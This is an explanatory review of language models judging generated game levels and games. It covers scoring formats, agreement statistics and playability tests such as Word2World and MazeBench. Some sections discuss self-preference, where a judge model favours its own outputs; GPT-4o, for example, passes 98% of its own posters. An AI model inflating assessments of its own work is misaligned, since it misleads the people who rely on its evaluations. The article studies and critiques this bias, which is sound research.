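# Language models as judges of their own generated content: agreement with conventional metrics, and self-preference

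## What does it mean for a language model to judge its own work?

A large language model is a program trained on text to produce more text. People use these models to write stories, game levels and, more recently, complete games. A model can also evaluate content that it or another model has written. In this practice, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge", someone prompts a model to score, rank, or pass or fail a piece of content and uses the reply as a measurement. The judge is the model that gives the verdict, the generator is the model that produced the content, and the artefact is the content itself. In self-evaluation, the same model is both generator and judge, with a different prompt for each role.

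Suppose someone asks a model for a small dungeon level in which the player has to pick up a key and then walk to a door. The model replies with eight lines of characters:

```
XXXXXXXXXX
XP..X...KX
X...X....X
X...XXXXXX
X........X
X.....X..X
X.....X.DX
XXXXXXXXXX
```

An X is a wall, a dot is floor, and P, K and D mark the player, the key and the door. The person then starts a fresh conversation with the same model, pastes in the grid and asks for a score out of 100. Say the answer comes back as 85, with some praise for the layout. But nobody can finish this level, because walls surround the key's room on all sides. (Replace the fifth character of the third line with a dot and the problem goes away.)

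In the fresh conversation, the model has no record of having written the level. It receives the grid and scores it by the same procedure it would use for anyone else's. A judge may still favour its own outputs, a tendency researchers call self-preference.

### What the judge receives

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function with two inputs, an instruction and some content. The instruction contains the original request, the required form of the verdict, and any extras, such as a rubric (written criteria and a scale) or reference material. The content is one or more artefacts. The judge returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation.

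For the dungeon, this means the judge gets the request, perhaps the list of symbols, the grid as one long string, and a sentence asking for a number. It doesn't get a running game. In *Level Generation Through Large Language Models*, Todd, Earle and colleagues (2023) trained models to write levels for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They point out that a language model processes a level as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Two levels of the same size may even produce different numbers of tokens. A person looking at a screen can easily see that one tile is directly below another, but the model has to work this out from positions in the string.

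Whoever builds the test decides how much else to show the judge. *Word2World* (Nasir, James and Togelius, 2024) asked for a coherence score of up to 100 and supplied the story behind the level along with the tile key and the grid. *Movie2Game-Bench* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had models turn films into browser games and gave its judges records of play, screenshots and evidence from the code.

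The simplest format is a single score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical template, which casts the model as an expert evaluator and has it reason step by step before giving a rating from 1 to 10. In the pairwise format, the judge picks the better of two artefacts. With more than two, it can rank them all.

The judge can also compare the work against a reference answer. This helps a lot when a correct answer exists. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash check whether long pieces of reasoning had reached the right answer, a reference raised its accuracy from 60% to 89%. But the judge relies on the reference even when it is wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave models false solutions to the physics questions they were marking, and the models' marks moved further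 from the human ones. A dungeon has no correct answer, so a reference level could serve only as an example of good work.

A checklist breaks the verdict into many small questions, and a program adds up the answers. *AAAWorld* (2026), a benchmark of generated 3D games, has a model operate each game in a browser. A game scores zero if it fails any of six initial conditions, such as reaching a screen that isn't blank. Otherwise, it receives marks on 41 items in ten categories, rescaled to 100. Xie and colleagues use 103 questions, of which three judges answer 102 by majority vote and a program answers the other. For the dungeon, a checklist might ask whether there is exactly one player, whether there is a key, and whether the player can reach it. The first two questions are easy, but the judge in the example got the third wrong, and putting it on a list doesn't make it easier to answer.

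The choice of scoring format affects how finely a judge distinguishes between answers. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, gave three judges the same 15,406 chatbot answers under five formats. On a 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values and put between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores on multiples of five. The researchers measured how fine the scale was in practice by inverting the probability that two randomly chosen answers receive the same score. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash that probability was 0.143, so its 0–100 scale was equivalent to about seven evenly used levels. Across judges and two ways of calculating, the figure ranged from 7 to 12, compared with three or four for a 1–5 scale. The gap between an 85 and an 87 for two dungeons therefore probably means very little.

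Pass/fail verdicts were even coarser, with several answers to the same prompt tying for the top in 77–78% of cases. Pairwise formats produce fewer ties at the top, but they introduce position bias. Two judges favored whichever answer came second, and the third favored the first. When asked to compare an answer with itself, the third judge declared a tie only 42% of the time. These results hold for judges that output their single most likely verdict. Averaging over the probabilities of the verdicts would break many of the ties.

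### Why people use judges

Researchers use language models as judges mostly because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. To get dependable ratings, *AAAWorld* recruited over 1,000 volunteers and kept 63 after several qualifying rounds, who played for 321 hours and produced 11,794 usable ratings of 979 game versions. Chen and colleagues paid experts about $2,260 to annotate 640 research reports averaging about 10,000 tokens each. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 judge models, ranging from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens. At those prices, a judge could read all 640 reports once for about $1 to $32, not counting the prompts and replies.

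Researchers sometimes use a language model as a judge because the output would otherwise go unrated. *Real-Time World Crafting* (2025), a study of models that turn plain-language descriptions into game behaviour, used GPT-4.1 as its judge because large-scale human evaluation was "infeasible". The judge scored results from 1 to 5 on criteria such as creative alignment, which is how well the result captured what the user had in mind. The researchers first tested the judge on 80 handmade examples to see whether it scored the good ones higher.

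Judges are also attractive because they can score qualities that no program computes, such as creative alignment. A program can confirm that a game starts and responds to the keyboard, but *AAAWorld* notes that two games that both run can differ a great deal in how they look, how deep their mechanics go and how the controls feel. Programs also can't measure whether a dungeon suits its story. A judge will score any of these qualities, but its scores need to be checked against something else to see how far they can be trusted.

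### The conventional metrics

The model's judgment is often compared with a conventional metric, a score that a fixed program computes. For game levels, the most important metric is playability, whether a player can complete the level, which a path-finding program normally checks. The A* search algorithm, for instance, starts from the player's position and tries moves, most promising first, until it reaches the goal or runs out of options. In the dungeon above, it would search every reachable tile without finding the key. Todd and colleagues stopped their search after 150,000 steps and counted any level still unsolved as unplayable, so their playability figures are a lower bound.

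Novelty measures how much a level differs from existing ones, typically those in the training data. Todd and colleagues count the single-character edits needed to turn one level into another, and call the two distinct if the number is above five. The broken dungeon and its repaired version differ by one character, so they count as the same level. To measure diversity within a batch, they find the largest group of generated levels that are all distinct from one another and divide its size by the number generated. Researchers still use measures of this kind. *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning* (2026) reports playability, the rate of duplicates and the percentage of tiles that differ between levels.

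Another way to compare two levels is to measure how much space is saved by compressing them together rather than separately. Beukman, James and Cleghorn (2022), in *Towards Objective Metrics for Procedurally Generated Video Game Levels*, showed a weakness of this measure using mazes that all had the same route from start to finish but had unreachable parts filled at random. The compression measure rated most pairs as very different. Their own measure, which compares the moves an A* program makes in each level, rated them all as identical, which is how a player would experience them.

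Older metrics for text compare it with a reference that a person wrote. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases the two texts share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a paraphrase can also raise the score. All three are limited because a story can be good without resembling any particular reference.

Programs can also be wrong. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) describes a quick playability check for the game Lode Runner that leaves out digging, one of the player's abilities. Only 22.67% of the game's original levels pass this check, so a judge that disagreed with it might well be right.

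### Calculating agreement

In a made-up example, a sound path-finding program finds 80 of 100 levels like the dungeon playable. The judge passes 95 of the same 100.

| | Playable | Unplayable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 78 | 17 | 95 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and the program agree on 78 playable levels and 3 unplayable ones, so raw agreement is 81%. Whether that is high depends on how much agreement to expect by chance. The usual estimate uses a method from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, which *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes as an "always guess" model. It assumes that both raters keep their totals but assign their verdicts at random. Both would then label a level playable in 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of cases and unplayable in 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%, so chance agreement is 77%.

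Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.81 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. A judge that passed every level without looking would reach 80% raw agreement and a kappa of exactly 0. The judge in the example is barely better than that, and the reason is in the middle column of the table. Of the 20 unplayable levels it accepted 17. These are false passes, artefacts that the judge accepts and the trusted check rejects. The proportion isn't far-fetched, either: in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) the model GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, called 25 of 28 unsolvable mazes solvable. (With medium reasoning it was 6 of 28.)

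Real judges show the same kind of gap between percent agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and found that a judge with "85% agreement" had a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 85% leaves out pairs that the human raters called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. With two equally common labels and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

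Critics of kappa rightly object that its value depends on how common each label is. A hypothetical judge that is right about 95% of playable levels and 95% of unplayable ones has a kappa of 0.90 on 1,000 levels split evenly between the two. If only 20 of the 1,000 are unplayable, its kappa drops to about 0.41, although it is just as accurate on each kind of level. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results for this reason and reports, among other things, a variant that fixes chance agreement at 50%. For the 100 levels above, that variant gives 0.62 instead of 0.17. Both figures come from the same table, so a kappa means little unless the reader knows how chance agreement was defined.

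*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that correcting for chance is unnecessary when the truth is known. It recommends averaging the share of good items that the judge accepts and the share of bad items that it rejects. In the example, these are 97.5% and 15%, for an average of 56%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. This measure seems better than kappa for playability, where a program supplies the truth. Kappa makes more sense for comparing two human raters or two judges when neither is the authority. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both kappa and raw agreement, so that readers can tell a poor judge from a lopsided set of labels. Reporting the four counts in the table would be even better, since all of these figures can be calculated from them.

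### Ranking well and scoring well

Scores out of 100 need other tools. Suppose people rate five levels at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the judge gives the same levels 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 (invented numbers again). The judge has ranked the levels correctly but scored each one 40 points too high.

Rank correlation measures the first of these facts. Spearman's rho compares the items' positions in the two orderings, and here it is 1, the maximum. Kendall's tau takes the number of item pairs that the two raters order the same way, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. It is also 1. Mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between the two raters' scores, measures the second fact. Here it is 40.

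A marker can also get the average and spread of the marks right but rank the essays wrongly. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays with marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a marker who gives the same five marks in reverse order. The average and spread match exactly and the mean absolute error is only 4.8 marks, but the rank correlation is −1.

Both patterns occur in practice. Xie and colleagues had ten people play 100 of the generated games, one person per game, and had three models play the same games and fill in the same questionnaire. Gemini-4-Argon's ranking of the games was closest to the human ranking, with a rho of 0.61, but its scores averaged 20.6 points above the human scores on a 100-point scale. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores averaged only 1.2 points above the human scores, but its rho was the lowest of the three, at 0.38. Its average difference was small because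 its overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out, and its mean absolute error was 13.3 points. Some of this error must come from the human scores, since each one reflects a single person's taste.

Which measure matters depends on how the score will be used. Someone who generates ten dungeons and keeps the best one needs only the ranking, so a judge that scores every dungeon 40 points too high still works. Keeping every dungeon that scores above 70 requires the scores themselves to be accurate. Comparing generators also requires this if the judge scores one generator's dungeons too high but not the others'.

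Ties make agreement harder to measure. Of the two common versions of Kendall's tau, tau-a counts a tie as no agreement, while tau-b adjusts for ties. Gondara and colleagues give the example of three items whose true order is a, b, c, and a pass/fail judge that accepts a and b and rejects c. Tau-b is 0.82 and tau-a is 0.67, yet someone using this judge to pick the best item would get a only half the time. In their data for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, pass/fail was the best of the five formats by tau-b and the worst by tau-a.

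Agreement also depends on whether one compares scores for single artefacts or averages. *GameAnything* (2026) compared its game judge with two human annotators on 40 games from six models. The judge's average scores put the six models in the same order as the annotators' did, but its scores for individual games were off by 8.8 points on average. Errors on single games tend to cancel out in an average, so good agreement about systems (system-level agreement) is weak evidence of good agreement about single artefacts (item-level agreement). Someone who has just generated a dungeon needs item-level agreement, because they want to know whether to trust the score of that one dungeon.

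### Agreement with whom?

To interpret a claim that a judge "agrees 81% of the time", readers need to know what it agrees with. The gold label, the verdict a study treats as correct, can come from a program, from people or from other models, and these three kinds of label don't measure the same thing.

A program gives the same answer every time, but it measures only what someone designed it to measure. People's judgments often differ from the program's. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares human estimates of how games will turn out with the approximate result of perfect play, for the 78 games where that result could be computed. The human estimates accounted for 62% of the variation in the computed values, and a search program's estimates accounted for 89%. A judge that matched people perfectly would therefore look mediocre when compared with the computed values,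 and vice versa.

People also disagree with each other. Three markers at Durham University graded 1,151 answers to physics questions for Yeadon and colleagues, most of them worth only one or two marks, and all three gave the same mark in 76.7% of cases. People disagree more on questions of taste. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that two groups, three experts and five crowdworkers, had rated separately. One language-model judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality being rated, and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07.

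Each crowdworker predicted the rest of their group quite well, at 0.61 to 0.63, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the split between the crowd and the experts. The experts predicted the crowd no better than the judge did. The experts had seen one another's first-round scores before settling on their final ones, so the two groups differed in procedure as well as in skill. Narayanan doesn't claim to know which difference caused the split. Either way, one could report this judge as fairly good or as useless by choosing the panel.

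Agreement between judges is the easiest kind to obtain and the weakest as evidence. In *Movie2Game-Bench*, two judges scored how faithfully each game used its film, and their scores correlated at 0.91. The human players rated only the experience of playing, so we don't know whether people would have agreed with either judge about faithfulness. Gondara and colleagues used GPT-4's scores as their reference, so they avoid the word "accuracy".

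A judge's agreement with itself is an even weaker test. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a first requirement, because there is little point in comparing a judge's scores with anyone else's if a typo or an extra line break in the prompt shifts them. But passing this test proves little, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues examined, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly and still strongly favored answers based on their position.

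## How do level generators combine a model's own scores with path-finding?

Some level generators use a path-finding program to check whether a player can finish a level, and a language model to score other qualities, such as how well the level fits its story. An early example is Word2World, a 2024 system by Nasir and colleagues that turns stories into small top-down games. The models it used are long out of date, but the paper reports both kinds of score side by side, which still seems unusual.

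### From story to map

Word2World first has the model write a story of four or five paragraphs with eight objectives for the hero. From the story, the model extracts the characters, a set of tiles (grass, a stream, a wooden bridge) and the goals. It also lists the most important tiles, the walkable tiles and the objects the player can interact with. Each request to the model includes the output of the earlier ones.

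The model then draws the map as a grid of text symbols, first the landscape and then the characters and objects. A short program repairs common faults by keeping only the first copy of any repeated character, counting from the top left, and padding short rows so that all rows have the same length. The model also gives the position of each objective on the map.

The model then scores the map's coherence out of 100, based on how well the setting, characters and objectives match the story. An A* agent looks for paths to all the objectives, stopping after at most 1,000 iterations. Other programs measure the length of the path and how much the map differs from those of earlier rounds. In the next round, the model receives the previous map and its scores and draws a new map. The full system runs for three rounds.

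The path-finding isn't independent of the model, though, because A* gets both the walkable tiles and the locations of the objectives from it. A* therefore checks whether a level is playable under the model's own account of the rules. If the model had listed the wall tile X as walkable in the example dungeon, A* would have gone straight through the wall to the key, and the level would have counted as playable.

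### Six models compared

Nasir and colleagues ran the system ten times with each of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives the number of coherent and playable results for each model and the average reward it earned when it tried to play them.

| Model | Coherent | Playable | Reward as player (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 10 | 8 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 7 | 0.24 |
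| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 | 9 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 8 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 7 | 0.19 |

Coherence and playability rank the models in roughly the same order. The paper reports no agreement figure, but the six pairs of scores give a system-level Spearman's rho of about 0.76. With so few points, the approximate 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.97. The playability counts are also uncertain, since even the widest gap, 9 out of 10 against 5 out of 10, isn't statistically significant.

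A more capable model may be better at everything, including matching a map to a story and leaving the paths open. That would produce a correlation between the two columns even if the coherence score were useless for telling playable maps from unplayable ones. Checking this would require the scores for individual maps. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has seven coherent results and seven playable ones. If both counts cover the same ten maps, kappa could be 1, if the same seven maps passed both tests, or as low as −0.43, if only four did, which is the smallest possible overlap.

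For Claude 3 Opus, the same assumption means that two coherent maps were unplayable. The judge wasn't necessarily wrong, because its instructions were about the story, and a map can fit its story perfectly even if a wall blocks the only road.

The paper doesn't explain how it converted a score out of 100 into a count out of ten. It presumably used a threshold, but a count based on a threshold of 50 would mean something very different from one based on 90. The paper also doesn't state whether each model judged its own maps, though the algorithm's description specifies an "LLM for each step", which suggests that each did. If so, the coherence column reflects both the quality of the maps and the strictness of six different judges, and Opus gave its own maps their perfect 10. Opus completed the whole pipeline in only seven runs, fewer than its number of coherent or playable results. Perhaps the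 counts include maps from runs that failed later.

The models did much worse as players. Each one received the map, its own position and the position of the next objective, and wrote out a sequence of moves. It earned the full reward for completing an objective and less for only getting close. After two attempts, the average reward ranged from 0.19 to 0.34. The maps weren't the main problem, because A* could complete most of them. So a model could give a map high marks without being able to get through it, and anyone who had used these models as playtesters would have rejected many playable maps. (Spotting that a goal is unreachable is a different task from walking to it, and needs its own tests.)

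### Three rounds against one

Word2World produced playable maps 90% of the time with three rounds and 60% of the time with one. The experiment can't show that the model's self-evaluation works.

The later rounds supply the previous map, the coherence score, the A* result, the path length and the novelty score, all of which the single-round version lacks. Since the coherence prompt doesn't cover paths, the A* result seems more likely than the coherence score to explain any improvement in playability. Isolating the judge's contribution would require running the same three rounds without the coherence score, or with a random number in its place.

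Three rounds also give the model three tries. If each try had an independent 60% chance of producing a playable map, at least one of the three would be playable 94% of the time, even without feedback. This would explain the whole gain if the researchers counted a playable map from any round. They may not have, because the published algorithm returns the map from the last round. In that case, the improvement must come from something else, possibly luck. With ten runs per version, a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time even if the two versions were equally good.

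### Search without a judge

Generators can also use search without a model as judge. *ScriptDoctor* (Earle, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) has models write complete games in PuzzleScript, a small programming language for grid-based puzzle games. If a game compiles, a breadth-first search tries all one-move sequences on each level, then all two-move sequences and so on, until it finds a solution or has explored a million positions. A game succeeds if every level has a solution of more than ten moves. Otherwise, the model gets its code back with the error messages and search results, for up to ten attempts.

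This test is hard to pass. With human-made games as examples in the prompt, 93% of the games by OpenAI's o3-mini compiled, 47% had at least one solvable level, and 20% met the full standard. The figures for GPT-4o were 67%, 40% and 7%. The paper reports ten games per model, although these percentages fit fifteen better. The standard is also somewhat arbitrary because, as the researchers point out, many good human-made games have short solutions.

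The search has no information about a level's intended design. In one of GPT-4o's levels, the player moves a wizard and a rogue at the same time, and the wizard can teleport through some walls and destroy others without moving. The search found a solution that uses the wall-destroying power to put the rogue in the right place, but it's hard to say whether the puzzle works as intended. Earle and colleagues observed that their most complex games were often solvable or complex because of broken rules. They suggest showing a model frames of play in which a particular rule applies and asking it to diagnose the rule. That would be a much narrower task for a judge than scoring the whole game.

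Programs that only check whether code runs have the same weakness. In *Mage*, Liu and Tatar (2026) asked four open models to recreate 26 small games. Given plain-language descriptions, the models produced code that ran 43% of the time, but its rules for winning scored only about 0.12 out of 1 for matching the original game's. That score is an artefact, because three of the 26 games have no recorded path to victory and automatically score 1, which alone produces an average of 0.12. When the models were given structured descriptions instead, only 14% of the code ran, but the rules scored 0.82 to 1.00.

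This comparison probably exaggerates how empty the running games were. The matching program checks for the original's named parts and events, so a good game with different names would score zero. The structured description also contained the original's code, which makes a near-perfect match less impressive.

Programs can give graded feedback too, so a judge's score out of 100 is not the only way to give the generator more to work with than a pass or a fail. *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues, 2025) sets 12 content problems, from mazes to rules for arcade games, and scores each artefact between 0 and 1 by how close it came to passing. A maze on the default 14 × 14 grid, for example, needs a path at least 28 tiles long. Khalifa and colleagues warn that a top score means solving only the benchmark's formulation of the problem.

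### Separate jobs for the judge and the program

In newer work, the program and the judge may check different things. *MAGIC* (Fan, Fung and colleagues, 2026) generates 3D game worlds made of several furnished rooms connected by doors and other portals. After the model has placed the furniture, the program checks the room with a flood fill, which starts at a portal and spreads to every open neighboring cell until it can go no further. The room passes only if the fill reaches every walkable cell.

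A flood fill from the door of the example dungeon would reach 31 of the 39 walkable tiles, for a score of 0.79, so the dungeon would correctly fail. The rule is strict, because even one sealed-off corner that the player has no reason to visit makes a room fail. When a room fails, the system tries new placements up to a limit and then keeps the best one.

To evaluate the finished worlds, another program walks to each portal and goes through it. A language model that can process images judges only whether the portal looks right. This division of work seems sensible, but nobody can compare the model's judgments with the flood fill's results because the two never assess the same thing.

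A program can sometimes do the judging too. In *Text-to-Level Diffusion Models With Various Text Encoders for Super Mario Bros* (2025), a program writes a caption for each generated level and compares it with the prompt, concept by concept. This is possible because the captions, unlike a free-form story, can mention only a fixed list of concepts. An A* agent tests whether a player can beat the level. The researchers call this agent "not perfect", so a level it can't beat may still be playable.

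For level generators, a judge's verdicts on playability next to a solver's verdicts on the same levels remain hard to find.

### A judge and programs on the same designs

The closest work to a direct comparison is on game interfaces. In *GameUIAgent* (Zeng, An and colleagues, 2026), models designed character cards and similar panels as structured files, which a program turned into images. GPT-4o scored the images from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including layout and readability, while programs took measurements from the files.

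For 49 designs by DeepSeek V3, the contrast between text and background predicted the judge's score better than any other measurement, with a correlation of 0.51. The amount of content mattered much less. Removing a worked example from the generator's prompt cut the number of elements by 38% and the variety of colors by 42%, but the average score fell only from 8.0 to 7.9. Zeng and colleagues call this a blind spot. They may be right, although a plain card can look as good as a busy one. The two sets of designs also went through different renderers, which matters for the comparison.

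The researchers rendered the same 27 design files in three ways. The average score was 4.42 with flat colors, 3.44 with added gradients and shadows, and 5.96 when the renderer also corrected the layout. The score for a visual artefact therefore depends partly on the program that displays it.

The judge also caught failures that the file check missed. Removing the design rules from the prompt lowered the average score to 4.8, even though every file was valid. Elsewhere, some valid files produced blank images.

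Zeng and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the designs rather than from the judge or chance. Three runs of GPT-4o on the 49 designs had a correlation of 0.555, although their average scores were almost identical (8.02, 8.03 and 8.06). When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same 20 designs, the correlation was 0.021, which is practically no agreement.

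Part of the reason is that GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.40 points, which left little variation for the judges to agree on. But the judges also disagreed about substance. GPT-4o's scores for completeness averaged 5.65, while Claude's averaged 7.15. The researchers argue that only the repeat-run figure matters for their system, because it compares successive versions of a design using a single judge. This is reasonable for finding out which version GPT-4o prefers, but it gives no reason to expect that another judge, or a player, would prefer the same one.

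### Testing a judge against known answers

Some game content has no equivalent of a path-finder, so researchers have to check the judge in another way. *Real-Time World Crafting* used 80 handmade scripts, of which 50 were for magic spells and 30 were for cellular automata (here, simulated materials, such as a drifting gas, whose cells follow local rules). Half the scripts were good, and the researchers made the bad half by shortening good scripts or replacing parts of them at random.

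GPT-4.1 scored each script on four criteria. For spells, the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, where guessing would give 0.50. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good script gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. The reported F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.90 are less impressive than they look, because a judge that passed every script would get 0.67, and because they are the maximum values over possible cut-offs on the same 50 scripts. Random damage may also be easier to spot than the mistakes models make.

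For automata the AUC ranged more widely, from 0.70 to 0.96. The lowest value was for structural coherence, meaning whether the script follows the logic of its language. GPT-4.1 and a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also agreed least on this criterion, with a weighted kappa of 0.23, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 on the other three. The order of the rules matters in these scripts, so a judge has to work through what would happen step by step. Of the four criteria, structural coherence is the one that running the script would test best.

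Six people then played the game and rated the results. Their ratings correlated weakly with the judge's on creative alignment (0.37) and following instructions (0.34), and did not correlate significantly on emergence, which is whether the result went beyond the request in a good way. The players had watched the spells in action, whereas the judge had only read the code.

### When the judge wrote the training examples

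A judge can be related to the generator without being the same model. In *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models*, Munk, Valdivia and Burelli (2026) trained a small model to write posters that smear a rival in a medieval role-playing game, using 1,440 examples written by GPT-4o. They also used GPT-4o as the judge, reasoning that the small model only had to match its teacher. To pass, a poster had to meet all seven criteria, which included using the supplied gossip and appealing to its audience.

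GPT-4o passed 98% of its own posters, 92.5% of the small model's and 78% of those from a heavily compressed version of the small model. To check for bias, the first author rated 400 posters. At a moderate standard, the first author passed 92% of GPT-4o's posters, 80% of the small model's and 53% of the compressed version's. Agreement with these ratings was low for GPT-4o (kappa of 0.155) and somewhat better for Claude Sonnet 4 (0.284).

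Munk and colleagues then divided the human failure rate by the judge's. With GPT-4o as judge, this ratio was 27 for its own posters, 9.8 for the small model's and 3.3 for the heavily compressed version's. With Claude Sonnet 4, the corresponding ratios were 2.4, 2.0 and 1.2. They conclude that GPT-4o is biased mainly toward its own writing and only weakly toward its student's.

They may be right, but the ratio is unreliable because one more failure changes it a lot when a judge fails almost nothing. The figure of 27 is also hard to reconcile with the pass rates above, which would give a ratio of about 4 (8% human failures against 2% for the judge), although the judge's rate comes from a larger sample. GPT-4o's own posters were also the best in the set, so it would produce the same pattern if it overlooked minor faults in good writing, whoever wrote it. Claude Sonnet 4's ratios fall in the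 same order, though it wrote none of the posters.

The pass rate depended heavily on the judge. GPT-4o-mini passed nearly every poster, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 20%, mainly because it failed most of them on a criterion about staying within the game world and its constraints. The human rater passed 95% of the posters on that criterion. The more capable judges still all ranked GPT-4o first and the heavily compressed model last.

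Language models still judge their own output in current work. *GREP* (2026), which evaluates generated rooms, uses GPT-5.6 Sol as both the judge and one of the generators being compared. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5 as a second judge on six scenes, but they acknowledge that six scenes are too few to show whether either judge favors its own model family.

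## Can a model tell whether a level can be completed?

A short program can determine whether a level can be completed, so the question is a fair test of a judge. The best current models rarely make mistakes on plain mazes of moderate size. Earlier in 2026, strong models did well only if they reasoned at length before answering, and without that reasoning they classified almost every level as playable.

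### Searching the dungeon by hand

Breadth-first search visits tiles in order of their distance from the start. It numbers the player's tile 0, then numbers every open tile next to it 1, every open tile next to those that has no number yet 2, and so on. The search ends when it reaches the goal or when a round adds no tiles. For the example dungeon, with the key as the goal, the result looks like this:

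```
 X  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  X
 X  0  1  2  X  .  .  .  K  X
 X  1  2  3  X  .  .  .  .  X
 X  2  3  4  X  X  X  X  X  X
 X  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10  X
 X  4  5  6  7  8  X 10 11  X
 X  5  6  7  8  9  X 11 12  X
 X  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  X
```

The first round adds two tiles, one to the right of the player and one below. In round 6 the search starts along the corridor to the right, and in round 12 it reaches the door in the bottom corner. Round 13 adds nothing, so the search ends with 31 numbered tiles, and the key isn't among them. This proves that the key is out of reach, because any route to it would have to include a move from a numbered tile to an open tile without a number, and no such move exists.

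If a dot replaces the fifth character of the third line, the search reaches the key after 9 moves and the door after another 15. Those 24 moves prove that the repaired level is playable, and anyone can check them one at a time without looking at the rest of the map.

The broken dungeon has no such list of moves. To prove it unplayable, one has to check all 31 reachable tiles or identify a complete barrier. The barrier is six wall tiles, two to the left of the key's room and four below it, which together with the edge of the map close the room off. A single overlooked gap would invalidate either proof. A* doesn't save time here, because trying promising moves first helps only when a route exists.

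Keys and boxes make the search larger. A full check of the dungeon has to track whether the player holds the key, which doubles the number of possible situations from 39 to 78, and each further key or switch can double it again. In Sokoban, the check also has to track the positions of all the boxes. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) cites Joseph Culberson's proof that deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The shortest solution can be exponentially long, so even a playable level may have no proof short enough to check quickly.

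### With and without reasoning

MazeBench, the benchmark from *From Pixels to BFS*, provides the most direct evidence. It has 110 maze images, from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20 tiles. A breadth-first search found a route to the treasure in 79 of the mazes and no route in the other 31. Models had to state, without using code or other tools, whether a route exists and, if so, give a shortest one.

OpenAI's models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Of the 28 unsolvable mazes mentioned earlier, which are part of the main set of 100, GPT-5.4 accepted 25 as solvable with reasoning off and 6 with reasoning set to medium.

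With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 judged 71% of the mazes in the main set correctly, below the 72% that a judge would get by always answering "reachable". It was right about 68 of the 72 reachable mazes but only 3 of the 28 unreachable ones, a balanced accuracy of 53%, where chance is 50%. If a judge with these error rates filtered 100 new levels, 20 of them unplayable, about 19% of the levels that passed would still be unplayable, compared with 20% before filtering. With the false-pass rate for medium reasoning, the share would be about 5%.

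The published figures for medium reasoning are not quite consistent. The leaderboard lists 95 correct verdicts out of 100 for GPT-5.4, which means five errors in total, not six. The paper also reports that the model recognized 93% of unreachable mazes. This matches 13 of 14 in a group of only unreachable mazes, whereas 22 of 28 would be 79%. In the same group of 14, GPT-5.5 got 2 right with reasoning off and all 14 with low or medium reasoning.

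Reasoning matters because the models search for a route in words. Where their reasoning is visible, it shows them copying the image into a grid of symbols and then trying one route after another. An error in the copy can ruin the search. Claude Opus 4.6 copied a 9 × 9 maze as an 11 × 11 grid with misplaced walls, then found a 14-step route that ran through real walls. So a judge can wrongly pass a level and give a detailed route as support, and only a check against the actual map would reveal the error.

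Giving a model the maze as text removes the copying step. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90 of the 100 mazes when it received them as text symbols, compared with 31 from images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 6 to 80, although its text run also allowed some reasoning, a setting that lowered its image score to 2. A judge that reads levels as text should therefore do better than image scores suggest. These counts may also understate how well the models judge playability, because a maze with a reachable goal counted as solved only if the model gave an exact shortest route.

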